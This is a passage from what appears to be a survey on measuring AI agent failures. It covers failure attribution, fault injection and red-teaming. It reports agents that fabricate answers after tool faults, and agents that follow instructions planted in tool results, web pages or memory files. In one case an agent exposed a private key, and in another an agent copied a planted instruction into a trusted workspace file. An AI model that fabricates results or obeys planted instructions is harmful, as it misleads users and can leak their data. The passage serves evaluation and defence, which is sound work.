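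On all 184 Who&When runs, DeFA found the labelled step more often than seven other methods. The table shows four of the methods with GLM-5.2, one of three models that the researchers tried:

| Method | Right agent | Exact step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run | 62.5% | 17.9% | 68.5% |
| One step at a time | 46.7% | 27.2% | 60.9% |
| Repeated halving | 54.9% | 31.5% | 60.9% |
| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 71.7% |

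With the other two models, DeFA found the exact step in 48.9% and 50.0% of runs. Random choice would find it in about 14%, so reading the whole run was still a poor way to find the exact step, even with a model from 2026. Reading the whole run scored almost as well as DeFA in the last column, but that column is an easy test because most of these runs have at most 10 steps. Always guessing step 5 of a 10-step run would cover seven of the ten steps.

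The links seem to cause much of the improvement. Removing only the links that showed how errors had spread, while keeping the same suspects, lowered exact-step accuracy from 52.7% to 40.2%. But DeFA depends on the model reading the links correctly, and it found the labelled step in only 17.2% of runs with 33 to 130 steps. In about 17% of all runs, the labelled step was not among the final suspects, so the last stage could not have chosen it.

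Scores are much higher on Who&When Pro, a newer collection. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the collection's creators planted an error in a successful run and kept the run only if it then failed. On 300 of these runs, the whole-run judge found the planted step 69.7% of the time and DeFA 80.3%. The labels are more reliable because the researchers know which change made the run fail. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones, so the higher scores don't necessarily mean the methods will work better on real failures.

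### Replaying from a corrected step

Replay is the only one of the methods that directly tests whether a step was decisive. It restores the run to the moment before a suspected step, substitutes a correct action and lets the agent continue. DeFA instead uses a model to predict what would have happened after a correction.

One replay is weak evidence of whether a step caused the failure, because the same agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. If an agent succeeds half the time whenever it restarts, and an investigator changes ten harmless steps and replays the run once from each, the chance that at least one replay will succeed is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%. A harmless step would then look like the cause of the failure.

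The investigator therefore needs to replay each version many times and compare the corrected step with the original:

effect of step t = P(success | step t corrected) − P(success | step t unchanged)

If both success rates are near 50%, ten replays of each version give a standard error of about 22 percentage points for the difference between them, so even a 40-point difference could be chance. A hundred replays of each reduce the standard error to about 7 points. Testing every step of a 25-step run this way would take 5,000 replays, so it makes sense to first narrow the search to a few steps using a method that needs less compute.

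A correction might raise the chance of success from 20% to 60%, but the yes-or-no definition of a decisive step can't represent a partial improvement.

Replay also requires the investigator to restore the agent's surroundings as well as its memory. That is easy for files in a sandbox, but a website may have changed since the original run, and the Bellevue won't return the deposit. The investigator also has to write the correct action, which may reveal too much of the solution. If the investigator replaces step 2 with "book the Hotel Central, which accepts two nights", the replay will succeed because the investigator has solved the task.

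### Which judging suits which error

In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) compared judging whole runs with judging small parts of them. They copied research agents' runs and reports, planted one error in each copy, and checked that the error was there. The judge scored the original and the copy separately, and succeeded only if it gave the original the higher score. Ties counted as failures, so a judge that detected none of the errors could have a success rate close to zero.

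Judges that read everything at once did badly. The best of 14 models succeeded on 45.7% of reasoning errors, 54.5% of tool errors and 47.5% of errors in reports. In a smaller comparison, all four models did better when they looked at single steps or passages. With a list of scoring criteria, GPT-5.4 improved from 37.1% to 55.7% on errors in the runs and from 38.0% to 55.3% on errors in reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved from 24.1% to 55.4% on runs and from 32.5% to 56.9% on reports.

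GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were better at noticing omitted evidence, poor wording and incomplete coverage when they saw only the affected part, because a long text can hide such faults. They were better at noticing shallow reflection and drift from the topic when they read everything, because each part may look reasonable alone. The introduction to *Time to REFLECT* says that close reading helps most with large structural errors, which is hard to reconcile with these results. The test may also overstate the benefit of close reading, because in a real failed run nobody knows which step to show the judge, and checking all of them brings back the problem of false alarms.

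Together, these studies suggest different methods for different errors:

| Error | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| A wrong value, a faulty command or an unsupported claim | Judge each step against the evidence the agent had at the time |
| An unsuitable plan, an ignored requirement or drift from the task | Read the whole run |
| A false statement that later steps reuse | Trace the dependencies back to the step that introduced it |
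| A crash, or an answer that no agent wrote | Search the log for error messages before any judge reads it |
| Several mistakes that could each have caused the failure | Replay the run many times from each suspected step |

None of these methods suits the roughly 43% of failed runs in which Rahman and colleagues' annotators marked no mistake. A judge that has to name a step will name one even when no step was wrong. Scores on Who&When don't reflect this error, because every run in it has a labelled step. TRAVERSE lets a judge answer that no step was wrong. An investigator should allow that answer too and, when the judge gives it, look for what the agent never tried.

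## Planting faults to measure spread and recovery

Investigators can plant a fault in a run, a method engineers call fault injection. They then know where the run first went wrong and can concentrate on what follows. They can also repeat the task without the fault and compare the two runs to measure how much harm the fault did.

### The experiment step by step

Suppose an agent looks up an exchange rate on a website, converts an invoice and emails the total. To find out what a wrong rate would do, an investigator can proceed as follows:

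1. Run the task several times without a fault, to confirm that the agent normally completes it.
2. Choose a step and a fault, such as changing the rate on the page from 1.17 to 1.71.
3. Run the task many more times with the same model, harness and starting state, inserting the fault at that step.
4. Let each run continue to its end without further interference.
5. Record whether the fault reached the agent, whether a later step used it, and whether the final result was right.
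6. Compare these runs with the clean ones.

The clean runs should pass through the same software that inserts the fault, with the content left unchanged, in case the software itself affects the agent's behavior.

Three figures summarise the result:

propagation rate = runs in which a later step used the fault / runs in which the fault reached the agent

recovery rate = runs that used the fault and still succeeded / runs that used the fault

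loss in task success = success rate of clean runs − success rate of runs the fault reached

Here are some invented counts for the invoice task:

| | Runs | Correct total |
|---|---|---|
| Clean runs | 100 | 90 |
| Fault planned, but the agent never opened the page | 10 | 9 |
| Fault reached the agent, but no later step used it | 30 | 27 |
| A later step used the fault | 60 | 15 |

The fault reached the agent in 90 runs and spread in 60 of them, a propagation rate of 67%. The agent recovered in 15 of those 60, or 25%. Of the 90 runs, 42 succeeded, or 47%, which is a loss of 43 percentage points. Including the ten runs that the fault never reached would reduce the loss to 39 points. An investigator who drops those ten should also drop the clean runs in which the agent never opened the page, because those runs may have been easier or harder than the rest.

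Many studies use "recovery" to mean the success rate across all faulted runs, which is 47% here. That figure includes runs in which the agent had nothing to recover from.

A single planted fault shows only how the agent handles that fault, so tests need to vary where faults occur, how visible they are and how long they last. An early fault can affect more steps, but it also leaves the agent more time to notice. A plausible wrong number is harder to notice than an error message. Retrying is enough to get past a brief timeout, but a permanent outage requires a different approach, so a study that planted only brief timeouts would mostly measure whether agents retry.

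### Errors planted in written reasoning

Early experiments planted errors in a model's own text. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) altered numbers in written solutions to arithmetic problems and let the model continue. Models recovered more often from large, obvious errors than from small ones. Sometimes a model pointed out the error and corrected it, but sometimes it gave the right answer without mentioning the error, so the written reasoning no longer explained the answer.

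The running-sum experiment described earlier also planted wrong answers in a model's history, but it measured new errors rather than recovery. Unlike these models, an agent that receives a wrong value from a tool may have to check another source to find the error.

### Loud and silent tool faults

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) describes software that records an agent's clean run and then repeats it with one tool response changed. As long as the agent makes the same calls as in the clean run, it receives the recorded responses. Once it departs from that run, its new calls go to the real tools. A developer can then add a fix and test it against the same fault.

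The software offers twelve types of fault, with ten scenarios for each:

| Group | Faults | Scenarios passed, average of five agents |
|---|---|---|
| Tool execution | Timeout, server error, permission denied, changed data format | 92% |
| Data quality | Outdated data, contradictory data, answer to a different question, empty result | 48% |
| Security | Hidden instruction, poisoned tool description, false claim, attempt to extract data | 92% |

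In one scenario, a user asked for India's current population and the tool returned the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion. The tool's response included the year, but three of the five agents presented the figure as current. Every agent did worst on data faults, including DeepSeek, which passed 105 of the 120 scenarios overall. Mazumder and Lia wrote the data scenarios themselves and advise readers to treat the findings as a hypothesis.

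In *AgentCheck*, an agent can pass without completing the task. After a timeout, it passes if it acknowledges the problem and doesn't invent a value. The 92% pass rate for tool execution therefore shows that agents seldom hid these faults, but not how often they completed the task despite them.

Automatic retries raised the weakest agent's score on timeouts from 3 out of 10 to 10 out of 10. They worked because the fault affected only one numbered call, so the next call could succeed. Retries would not have helped during an outage that lasted all day. No remedy helped much with outdated data, since requesting an old figure again usually returns the same figure.

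In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) controlled whether faults persisted. Their agents worked with real files, databases and a local web server on 30 tasks, each with an alternative route to the answer. Retries had a 50% chance of success after a temporary fault, such as a timeout, and always failed after a persistent one, such as a missing file. The researchers sorted 2,100 faulted runs by four agents into correct answers, fabrications (wrong or unsupported answers stated as fact) and honest failures.

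| | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All faults | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |
| Incomplete data that looked complete | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up and reported revenue of $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750.

To check whether the content of a tool's response mattered, Kaynar and colleagues varied it while keeping the task, tool and persistence the same. Agents fabricated an answer in 35.2% of runs with misleading partial data, 19.8% with an empty result and 16.0% with an explicit refusal. When a tool returned partial or corrupted data, agents repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs, which left them little chance to notice the fault.

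When the researchers stopped agents from writing out their reasoning, the share of correct answers stayed the same, but fabrications rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. An instruction never to invent data reduced fabrications after explicit errors but not after incomplete data, because an agent that doesn't know its data are incomplete has no reason to apply the instruction.

The 38.3% rate for incomplete data is probably too low because it is a share of all 324 planned runs. In 17 of those runs the agent never made the targeted call, and in another 84 the fault changed nothing, for example because the response had only one row. If all the fabrications came from the other 223 runs, the rate was about 56%.

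The low recovery rate for permission faults was partly due to the standard set-up, which blocked agents from changing file permissions. When the researchers lifted the block, DeepSeek-V4's success rate after a permission fault rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while that of Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, rose only from 0% to 4.2%. The paper gives no success rate for runs without faults, so readers can't tell how much Llama-3.1-8B's overall 18.9% reflects the faults and how much it reflects the difficulty of the tasks.

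### Damage inside the model

A fault can also enter through the computer's memory. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (Rubey, Coalson and colleagues, 2026) flipped two bits in a randomly chosen model parameter. The damage lasted for the whole run, so the model had to recover while still damaged. The study included 6,814 clean and faulted runs, but it could measure recovery only on AgentDojo, a test in which agents take several turns and use tools.

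Two obvious errors appeared there. In a malformed tool call, the model's request doesn't match the format the tool requires. In a token storm, the model repeats a single token until it reaches its output limit.

| Model | Success after a malformed call | Success after a token storm | Success of all clean runs | Success of all faulted runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 24.4% | 0% | 56.0% | 52.3% |
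| Qwen3.8-27B | 25.9% | 0% | 51.0% | 57.0% |
| Granite4.1-30B | 3.3% | 0% | 32.0% | 28.4% |

Agents recovered from malformed calls in two ways. Some detected that the intended change had not happened and sent a corrected request. Others compared their request with the tool's description and found the mismatch.

The zero recoveries from token storms are weak evidence about the models' ability to recover. A token storm contains no valid action, and AgentDojo ends a run when a turn makes no progress, so the agent never got another turn. A harness that discarded the output and prompted the model again might have allowed some recoveries, though the damaged parameter could also have caused another storm.

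It is also unclear how many malformed calls the damage caused. Qwen3.8-27B had by far the highest rate, 61.4%, yet it succeeded more often with damage than without. It may write many malformed calls even without damage, but Rubey and colleagues give no rate for clean runs. They also describe the 61.4% both as a share of runs and as a share of tool calls. It can't be a share of the same runs that produced the 57.0% success rate. If 61.4% of those runs had contained a malformed call, and only 25.9% of the runs with a malformed call had succeeded, overall success could not have exceeded 54.5%.

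Some damage produced fluent, valid actions with the wrong content, such as a misread number. These errors are harder to count because checking the format doesn't reveal them.

### Lost and altered messages

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, planted faults in the messages between agents. Their software could drop, delay, replace or alter a message in transit. Of 16,200 planned faults, 15,882 reached their target. The faults affected a later step in 89.4% of runs, and 80.2% of all runs failed. Of the runs with a recorded effect on a later step, 10.3% still succeeded.

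The location of the fault made a large difference. In one set of website administration tasks, a team of agents working in sequence and using a DeepSeek model succeeded in 72.2% of runs when a message carrying an observation was lost, but in none when the final handoff of evidence was lost. The agent searched repeatedly, so it often had another chance to get the data after losing an observation, but the search was over by the final handoff. Of 110 runs in which this team or one with a supervisor lost an observation, 82 later received another table of data, and 74 of those succeeded. The other 28 all failed.

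The arrangement of the team mattered too:

- In the sequential team, evidence passed from a worker to a verifier and then to the agent that made the decision.
- In the hierarchical team, a supervisor gave the worker its task and received the evidence.
- The flat team was like the sequential one, but the worker also sent its evidence directly to the deciding agent.

The flat team succeeded in 53.0% of faulted runs, compared with 3.3% for the sequential team and 3.2% for the hierarchical one. This advantage is largely a result of the experiment's design. The flat team's direct route carried a copy of the evidence from before the fault, and five of the six kinds of fault in the main experiment struck the final handoff. When a fault struck before the routes divided, the flat team's advantage was less than one percentage point. The results show that an intact second copy helps, but the overall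 failure rate of 80.2% depends on the mix of faults and teams chosen for the experiment.

Zhou and colleagues also measured loss in a way that leaves out tasks the agents would have failed anyway. They matched each faulted run with a clean run of the same task and calculated

loss = faulted runs that failed although the matched clean run succeeded / faulted runs whose matched clean run succeeded

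The loss was 96.5% to 97.2% for the sequential and hierarchical teams, and 36.8% to 61.6% for the flat team, depending on the model. Agents' results vary between runs, so this measure needs its own baseline. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each run will show a loss of about 10% even if the fault is harmless. Pairing each clean run with a second clean run would show how much of the loss is due to chance.

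Faults were hardest to notice when they left a readable message. When part of the content was missing, 76.2% of the failures gave no immediate sign of trouble, compared with none when the final message never arrived. Some of these runs produced the right answer but still counted as failures because the evaluation also required the evidence to arrive intact.

A successful result can hide a fault in the same way. In one follow-up experiment, the flat team completed every task with a planted fault, but in 97.2% of the runs an agent had accepted incorrect evidence.

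Another follow-up varied how long the fault persisted. The researchers added a check that rejected bad evidence and requested it again. When the fault affected only the first handoff, the check raised the sequential team's success from 0 to 18 out of 18 runs. When the fault also affected the repeated deliveries, the team still failed every time.

### Whether the agent saw evidence of the fault

Suppose an airline's booking system reports that it has changed a passenger's flight, but the reservation is unchanged. One agent tells the passenger that the flight has changed and looks at the reservation only afterwards. Another looks first, sees the old flight, and still tells the passenger that the flight has changed. Both used the planted falsehood, so both count equally towards the propagation rate, even though the first failed to check before replying and the second ignored what it found.

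In *SSCBench*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) built their test around this difference. They ran five models on customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline, with 1,191 faulted runs. They included a fault only if the agent could have found evidence against it before first using the false information, and they gave a model faults only on tasks it had already solved once without one. For each run, they recorded when the evidence appeared and when the agent first used the affected fact. They call using the fault "adoption".

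The main analysis had 141 runs with the false confirmation of a changed booking. In 101 of them, the agent adopted the fault. The published figures for each model make it possible to split the runs by what the agent had seen:

| When evidence against the fault appeared | Runs | Runs that adopted the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent first used the fact | 57 | 17 |
| Afterwards | 27 | 27 |
| Never | 57 | 57 |

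Agents that saw the evidence in time ignored it in 30% of runs. The overall adoption rate of 72% overstates how often agents ignore evidence, because the 101 adoptions include all 84 runs in which agents had no timely evidence. In those runs, nothing had yet contradicted the system's confirmation.

The share of runs that avoided the error is therefore a product of two rates:

share that avoided the error = share that saw the evidence in time × share of those that heeded it = 57/141 × 40/57 ≈ 28%

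The same 28% could come from agents that always check but usually ignore the result, or from agents that seldom check but always act on what they find. Better reasoning might help agents that ignore the result, while agents that seldom check need a rule to check the booking. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, saw the evidence in none of its 30 runs and adopted the fault every time. GPT-5.6 Luna saw the evidence in time in all 29 of its runs and adopted the fault once.

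A small change to the test can alter these rates. When He and colleagues removed a cue that encouraged agents to read the reservation again, the number of runs with timely evidence fell from 54 of 115 to none, and adoptions rose from 76 to all 115. Someone comparing recovery rates from the two versions might think the agents had become worse at reasoning, although only the interface had changed.

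Another fault moved the return date of a round trip to before the outward flight. Agents adopted the wrong date in all 149 runs, even though the outward and return dates appeared in the same response. Here, the high adoption rate does mean that agents failed to use available evidence.

The word "recovery" can refer to preventing an error, withdrawing it or repairing its effects. In 26 of the 27 runs where the evidence arrived late, the agent no longer endorsed the false confirmation at the end. In 14 of the 17 runs where the agent had seen the evidence before adopting the fault, it still endorsed the confirmation. The late group looks much better if recovery means only that the agent's last statement was right, but those agents had already given the passenger false information, and a later correction doesn't undo whatever the passenger did in the meantime. *SSCBench* did not measure whether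 such effects were repaired.

Automatic measurement adds another source of error. The researchers compared several automatic judges with human labels on 120 faulted runs. One of the best, adapted from the diagnostic tool AgentRx, reported adoption in 16 of 30 runs where the agent had not adopted the fault. It located the first adoption exactly in 51% of cases. A judge that detects a planted fault may count it as adopted even when the agent did not rely on it, which would inflate the propagation rate.

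### Faults that never reach the agent

Sometimes the harness deals with a fault before the agent has to. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models with faults such as timeouts and server errors. Their score for fault robustness is

min(accuracy with faults / accuracy without faults, 1)

Most models scored close to the maximum, and the paper concludes that they handle technical failures gracefully.

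The software that plants the faults may explain much of this result. It starts a fault on 20% of calls. According to the published pseudocode, it then makes up to three attempts to complete the call itself, with preset success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent receives the fault only if all three attempts fail, which happens with probability

0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105

So about 10.5% of the faults, or 2.1% of all calls, reach the agent. According to the description beside the pseudocode, the agent may retry, but in the pseudocode the retries happen without involving the model.

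An agent that makes ten calls per task and cannot recover from even one fault would still score about 0.81, because it would receive no faults in 0.979¹⁰, or 81%, of its runs. If every planted fault reached it, it would score 0.8¹⁰, or 0.11. The test also barely covered the silent data faults that caused the most trouble in *AgentCheck*, because nine in ten of its faults were loud ones, such as timeouts.

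The score therefore measures how well an agent and an automatic retry system together cope with occasional, mostly loud faults. That may be useful to a company that runs the same kind of retry system. To measure the agent's own recovery, the investigator would have to count only the faults that reached the agent.

The opposite approach is to test the surrounding software without the agent. In the preprint *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) replayed 96 saved model responses while crashing the software that carried them out. "Idempotency" means that repeating a request has no further effect. Simpler versions of the software repeated the action in 117 of 200 trials that combined a crash with a repeated request, while the full version never did. Without a step that checked the outside system after a crash, the software still avoided duplicates. But in all 100 trials where the crash came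 just after the action, it couldn't determine whether the action had happened, so someone would still have to check whether, for example, a payment had gone through.

### The matching test for a single judgement

A classifier has no later steps, so it can't recover from a planted fault. The matching experiment changes the input in a way that shouldn't affect the answer and checks whether the label changes. If f(x) is the label for input x, and x′ is the altered input,

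sensitivity = share of inputs for which f(x′) ≠ f(x)

Suppose a kitchen detector labels 90 of 100 pictures correctly. After someone dims the pictures slightly, 8 correct labels become wrong, 3 wrong labels become correct, and 1 wrong label changes to another wrong label. The sensitivity is 12% because 12 labels changed, but accuracy falls only from 90% to 85% because the 3 corrections offset 3 of the new errors and the change from one wrong label to another has no effect on accuracy. Both measures are therefore worth reporting. An unchanged answer can still be wrong, as with the chart questions described earlier.

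Rabanser and colleagues used a similar test on whole agent runs. They had GPT-4o reword each task five ways, then divided the accuracy on these versions by the accuracy on the original. Models differed more on this test than on the test with faults. But an agent takes many steps after reading its instructions, so the result combines its sensitivity to wording with any recovery later in the run. Isolating the sensitivity would require comparing only the first decision.

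The altered input must also be as difficult as the original. One original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A rewritten version is easier because it mentions France and Paris, which gives away part of the answer.

An investigator can combine the two kinds of test for a system in which an agent relies on a classifier. Suppose dim light turns 8% of the detector's labels from right to wrong. In a separate experiment with planted labels, a wrong label spreads in two thirds of the robot's runs, and the robot recovers in a quarter of those. The share of meals that dim light spoils would then be

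0.08 × 0.67 × 0.75 ≈ 4%

This estimate depends on a planted wrong label having the same effect as a natural one. If the robot mislabeled the tomato because the kitchen was dim, its second look would be in dim light too, so it might recover less often than it did with planted labels.

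## Red-teaming single judgements and multi-step agents

Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs search for inputs that make a system fail. An ordinary test estimates how often the system fails on typical inputs. A red team looks for the worst case, so its result depends on both the system and how hard the team searched. An investigator who plants a fault usually chooses it in advance, while a red-teamer keeps changing the input until the system fails.

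### Attack success rate and the number of attempts

The usual score is the attack success rate:

attack success rate = successful attacks / attempts

If attempts are independent, the pass@k formula given earlier also gives the chance that at least one attack succeeds. Against a system that resists 99% of attacks, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and a 63% chance in 100 attempts.

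Real attempts are rarely independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a security firm. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% with ten and 99% with 100. Differences between scenarios could explain the gap. If attacks worked 10% of the time in half the scenarios and never in the other half, one attempt would succeed 5% of the time on average, but even 100 attempts would succeed in only half the scenarios.

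The success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. Participants could see how an agent responded before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. They made 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634 of them, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate was therefore 3.2% of all attempts, or 12.8% of submissions.

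In this competition, 0.5% of attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded, about a ninth of the model's single-attempt rate on the Gray Swan benchmark. The competition counted every attempt, including rough drafts, whereas The Decoder describes the benchmark's attacks as "very strong", so neither figure is the model's "true" rate.

A fixed set of attacks also becomes an easier test as developers learn to defend against it. In *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI systems, gives this as a reason to hold competitions, where people adapt their attacks to the current models. According to TechFeed, Anthropic stopped using an older set of attacks because Claude models had nearly reached the best possible score on it.

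### Searching for a picture that changes the label

For a classifier, the best-known search looks for a tiny change to an input that changes its label. If f(x) is the label for picture x, the tester looks for a picture x′ such that

f(x′) ≠ f(x), and no pixel value differs by more than ε

The limit ε keeps the change hard to see. An ε of 4/255 lets each colour value move by at most 4 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest.

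Such small changes can work because a picture contains many numbers. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528. Suppose the kitchen detector scores "tomato" 0.2 points above "apple", and a tiny change to any one number can shift that gap by 0.000002. If the tester chooses the direction of every change to favour "apple", the shifts add up to about 0.3 and the label becomes "apple". If the directions are random, most of the shifts cancel, and the typical total is about 0.0008. Ordinary tests with random noise can therefore miss this weakness.

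In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues introduced a fast way to choose the directions. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) applies a repeated version of it to four small, open vision-language models. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) cites earlier work that controlled a model's captions with changes of 1/255. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) reports using changes of at most 4/255 to make targeted substitutions, in which the tester chooses what the model will wrongly perceive.

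Calculating the best directions requires access to the model's internal numbers. A tester without that access has to use other methods, such as developing an attack on a similar model and hoping it also works on the target. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* cites one such test, in which 22% of attacks on Google Bard's image descriptions succeeded.

Success is harder to score for free text than for labels, where changes are easy to count. A caption's wording can change while its meaning stays the same, or the caption can read fluently but name the wrong object. *XSPA* (2026) therefore recommends judging the meaning of captions and answers, so the score also depends on the judge.

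Testers can also search for natural pictures that mislead a classifier, such as those in the SpuriVerse collection described earlier. Suppose a tester runs classifier A on 100,000 ordinary photographs and keeps 1,000 that it gets wrong. A will score 0% on these 1,000, and classifier B might score 40%, even if B makes more mistakes on ordinary photographs. The 1,000 photographs are useful for studying why A fails but unsuitable for comparing A with B.

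A third type of test changes something that shouldn't matter, such as the background or the brightness. The previous section covered how often one such change alters the label. A red team tries many changes and counts a picture as a failure if any of them alters its label. If each of ten harmless edits changes 5% of labels, the average sensitivity is 5%, but the share of pictures that fail at least once could be 5%, if the same pictures fail every time, or 50%, if no picture fails twice.

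Content classifiers that flag harmful text can work well on the inputs they were built for and badly on others. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used two classifiers designed for chat, Llama Guard and Qwen Guard, to protect agents that worked with files and typed commands. The tasks and attacks were chosen because the agents were especially vulnerable to them. Attacks succeeded 58.2% of the time without a defence and about 44% of the time with either classifier. Giving the agent explicit instructions about planted commands lowered the rate to 14.3%, although most models were tested with that defence on fewer tasks.

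Tests of single judgements check only whether a label is wrong, so they give the same score to an error that would spoil the robot's meal and an error that the robot would never use.

### From AgentDojo to the tests of 2026

Agents read material that strangers can write, such as web pages, emails and shared files. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in this material, hoping the agent will treat them as part of its task. A red team can test this by planting instructions in a tool result, a stored memory or an earlier turn of the conversation. It can also plant a false fact instead of an instruction.

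Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built one of the standard tests. It has 97 user tasks in simulated office, chat, travel and banking software. Each of its 629 security cases pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. For example, the user might ask the agent to pay a bill while the attacker wants it to send money elsewhere. The test reports three figures:

- benign utility, the share of user tasks solved without an attack
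- utility under attack, the share of security cases in which the agent solves the user's task and does nothing the attacker wanted
- targeted attack success rate, the share of cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal

Debenedetti and colleagues use ordinary code to check the final state of the simulated software, rather than a language model, because a successful injection might mislead the model too. They can also try several attacks on each case and count the case as broken if any works, which is closer to what a determined attacker would do.

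In 2024, the models solved fewer than 66% of the tasks even without an attack, and attacks on the best agents succeeded in fewer than 25% of cases. Adding a detector lowered the attack success rate to 8%. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker ones often failed to carry out the attacker's goal even after accepting it. Because a low attack success rate can therefore reflect a lack of skill, the test also measures benign utility, the share of tasks a model solves when there is no attack.

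Newer tests use longer tasks. INFUSE has 40 tasks, such as repairing or deploying software, and 56 attacks hidden in places like file contents and terminal output. Across 19 models and 26,220 runs without a defence, a language-model judge found that 19.6% of attacks succeeded. The rate was 15.4% when measured by code that looked for specific traces, such as a changed file. GPT-5 followed the hidden instructions in 26.3% of runs, yet it completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, so a user who checked only the finished work would usually have seen nothing wrong.

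The lowest rate, 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, came from runs that a spending limit had cut short, and Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating it as evidence of robustness. The same model's rate was 11.4% under the code checks. In a comparison with human labels, the judge tended to miss successful attacks.

The harness also matters. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 combinations of model, task and attack that had succeeded in their own simple harness and repeated them in Claude Code or Codex CLI, two commercial coding agents. Only 102, or 22.4%, succeeded again. Some of the others would probably have failed on a repeat in the original harness too, because agents behave differently from run to run and the researchers had selected only attacks that worked the first time. Repeating the attacks in both harnesses would show how much of the drop came from changing the harness.

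Leading models have become harder to attack. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the system card for Claude Opus 5, the report that Anthropic published with the model:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |

The rate for Opus 5 was 0.2% with one attempt. Anthropic helped develop the benchmark with Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes. TechFeed reports that it contains 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. A different set of scenarios could change the gaps between models.

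The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Anthropic's browser agent in 129 scenarios. If these were a random sample of all scenarios, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 2.3%. Attackers do not choose scenarios at random, so a determined one could succeed more often. Even at a failure rate of 0.2%, a planted web page that 10,000 agents read would mislead about 20 of them on average.

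### Read, believed, acted on and lasting harm

A test that uses planted content needs separate evidence of whether the agent read the content, treated it as true, acted on it or caused lasting harm. A single success rate does not show which of these happened.

An agent has read planted text if the text appeared in its context. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) separates this exposure from compliance, which means following the text's instructions. Without that separation, a test would credit an agent with resisting a planted page it never opened. INFUSE likewise does not count an attack as successful if the agent only noticed or quoted the planted text.

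A research agent can retrieve or cite a misleading source without believing it, so *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) looks at whether the agent's report endorses the false conclusion. The test used only material that several models had consistently classified as misleading, and research agents still adopted some of the material's conclusions.

In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote 196 false notices about matters such as payments, passwords and changed schedules. Each of five models rated a notice's credibility from 1 to 7, then received a user's request to act on it and simulated tools for doing so. Depending on the model, it still took the harmful action for 27% to 99% of the notices it had rated 3 or lower. Testers therefore can't assume that an agent will act only on statements it believes. However, the written rating may not reflect what the model believed, and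 the user's request gave it another reason to act.

Asking for a rating lowered the average rate of harmful actions by 15 percentage points. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the rate was 48% without the question and 29% with it. A tester who wants to know both what an agent believes and what it does should measure them in separate runs.

An agent can also carry out an attack only partly. *Divide and Inject* (2026) scores each run from 1 to 10. An agent that ignores the planted content gets 1 or 2, and one that mentions it without acting gets 3 or 4. Agents that act on it but choose the wrong tool or recipient score higher, those that come close score higher still, and 10 means the attack fully succeeded. A yes-or-no score would treat an agent that sent private data to a stranger other than the attacker's intended recipient as if it had ignored the attack.

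Harm can continue after a run ends. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) planted harmful instructions in files that coding agents read when they start work, then ran two working sessions with an unrelated session in between. Claude Opus 4.7 refused to expose a private key in both sessions of all ten trials, but the planted text was still in its files at the end of each one. A weaker model that used the same files later might have obeyed it.

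The attack success rate sometimes moved in the opposite direction to the harm. Another planted instruction told agents to install an outdated package with known security flaws. Claude Haiku 4.5 installed it in 80% of first sessions but only 10% of second ones, because the package was already installed. GPT-5.2 never installed it, so its attack success rate was zero, but in one case it copied the instruction into the most trusted file in the workspace and told the user to carry it out.

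A successful attack could also make the next one more likely to succeed. Haiku exposed the private key in 60% of first sessions and 100% of second ones. Gadgil and colleagues attribute the rise to the unsafe code Haiku wrote in the first session, which they say made the same code look normal in the second. With only ten trials per condition, much of the difference could be due to chance, but their explanation is consistent with the way language models imitate errors in their context.

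### A refund paid twice

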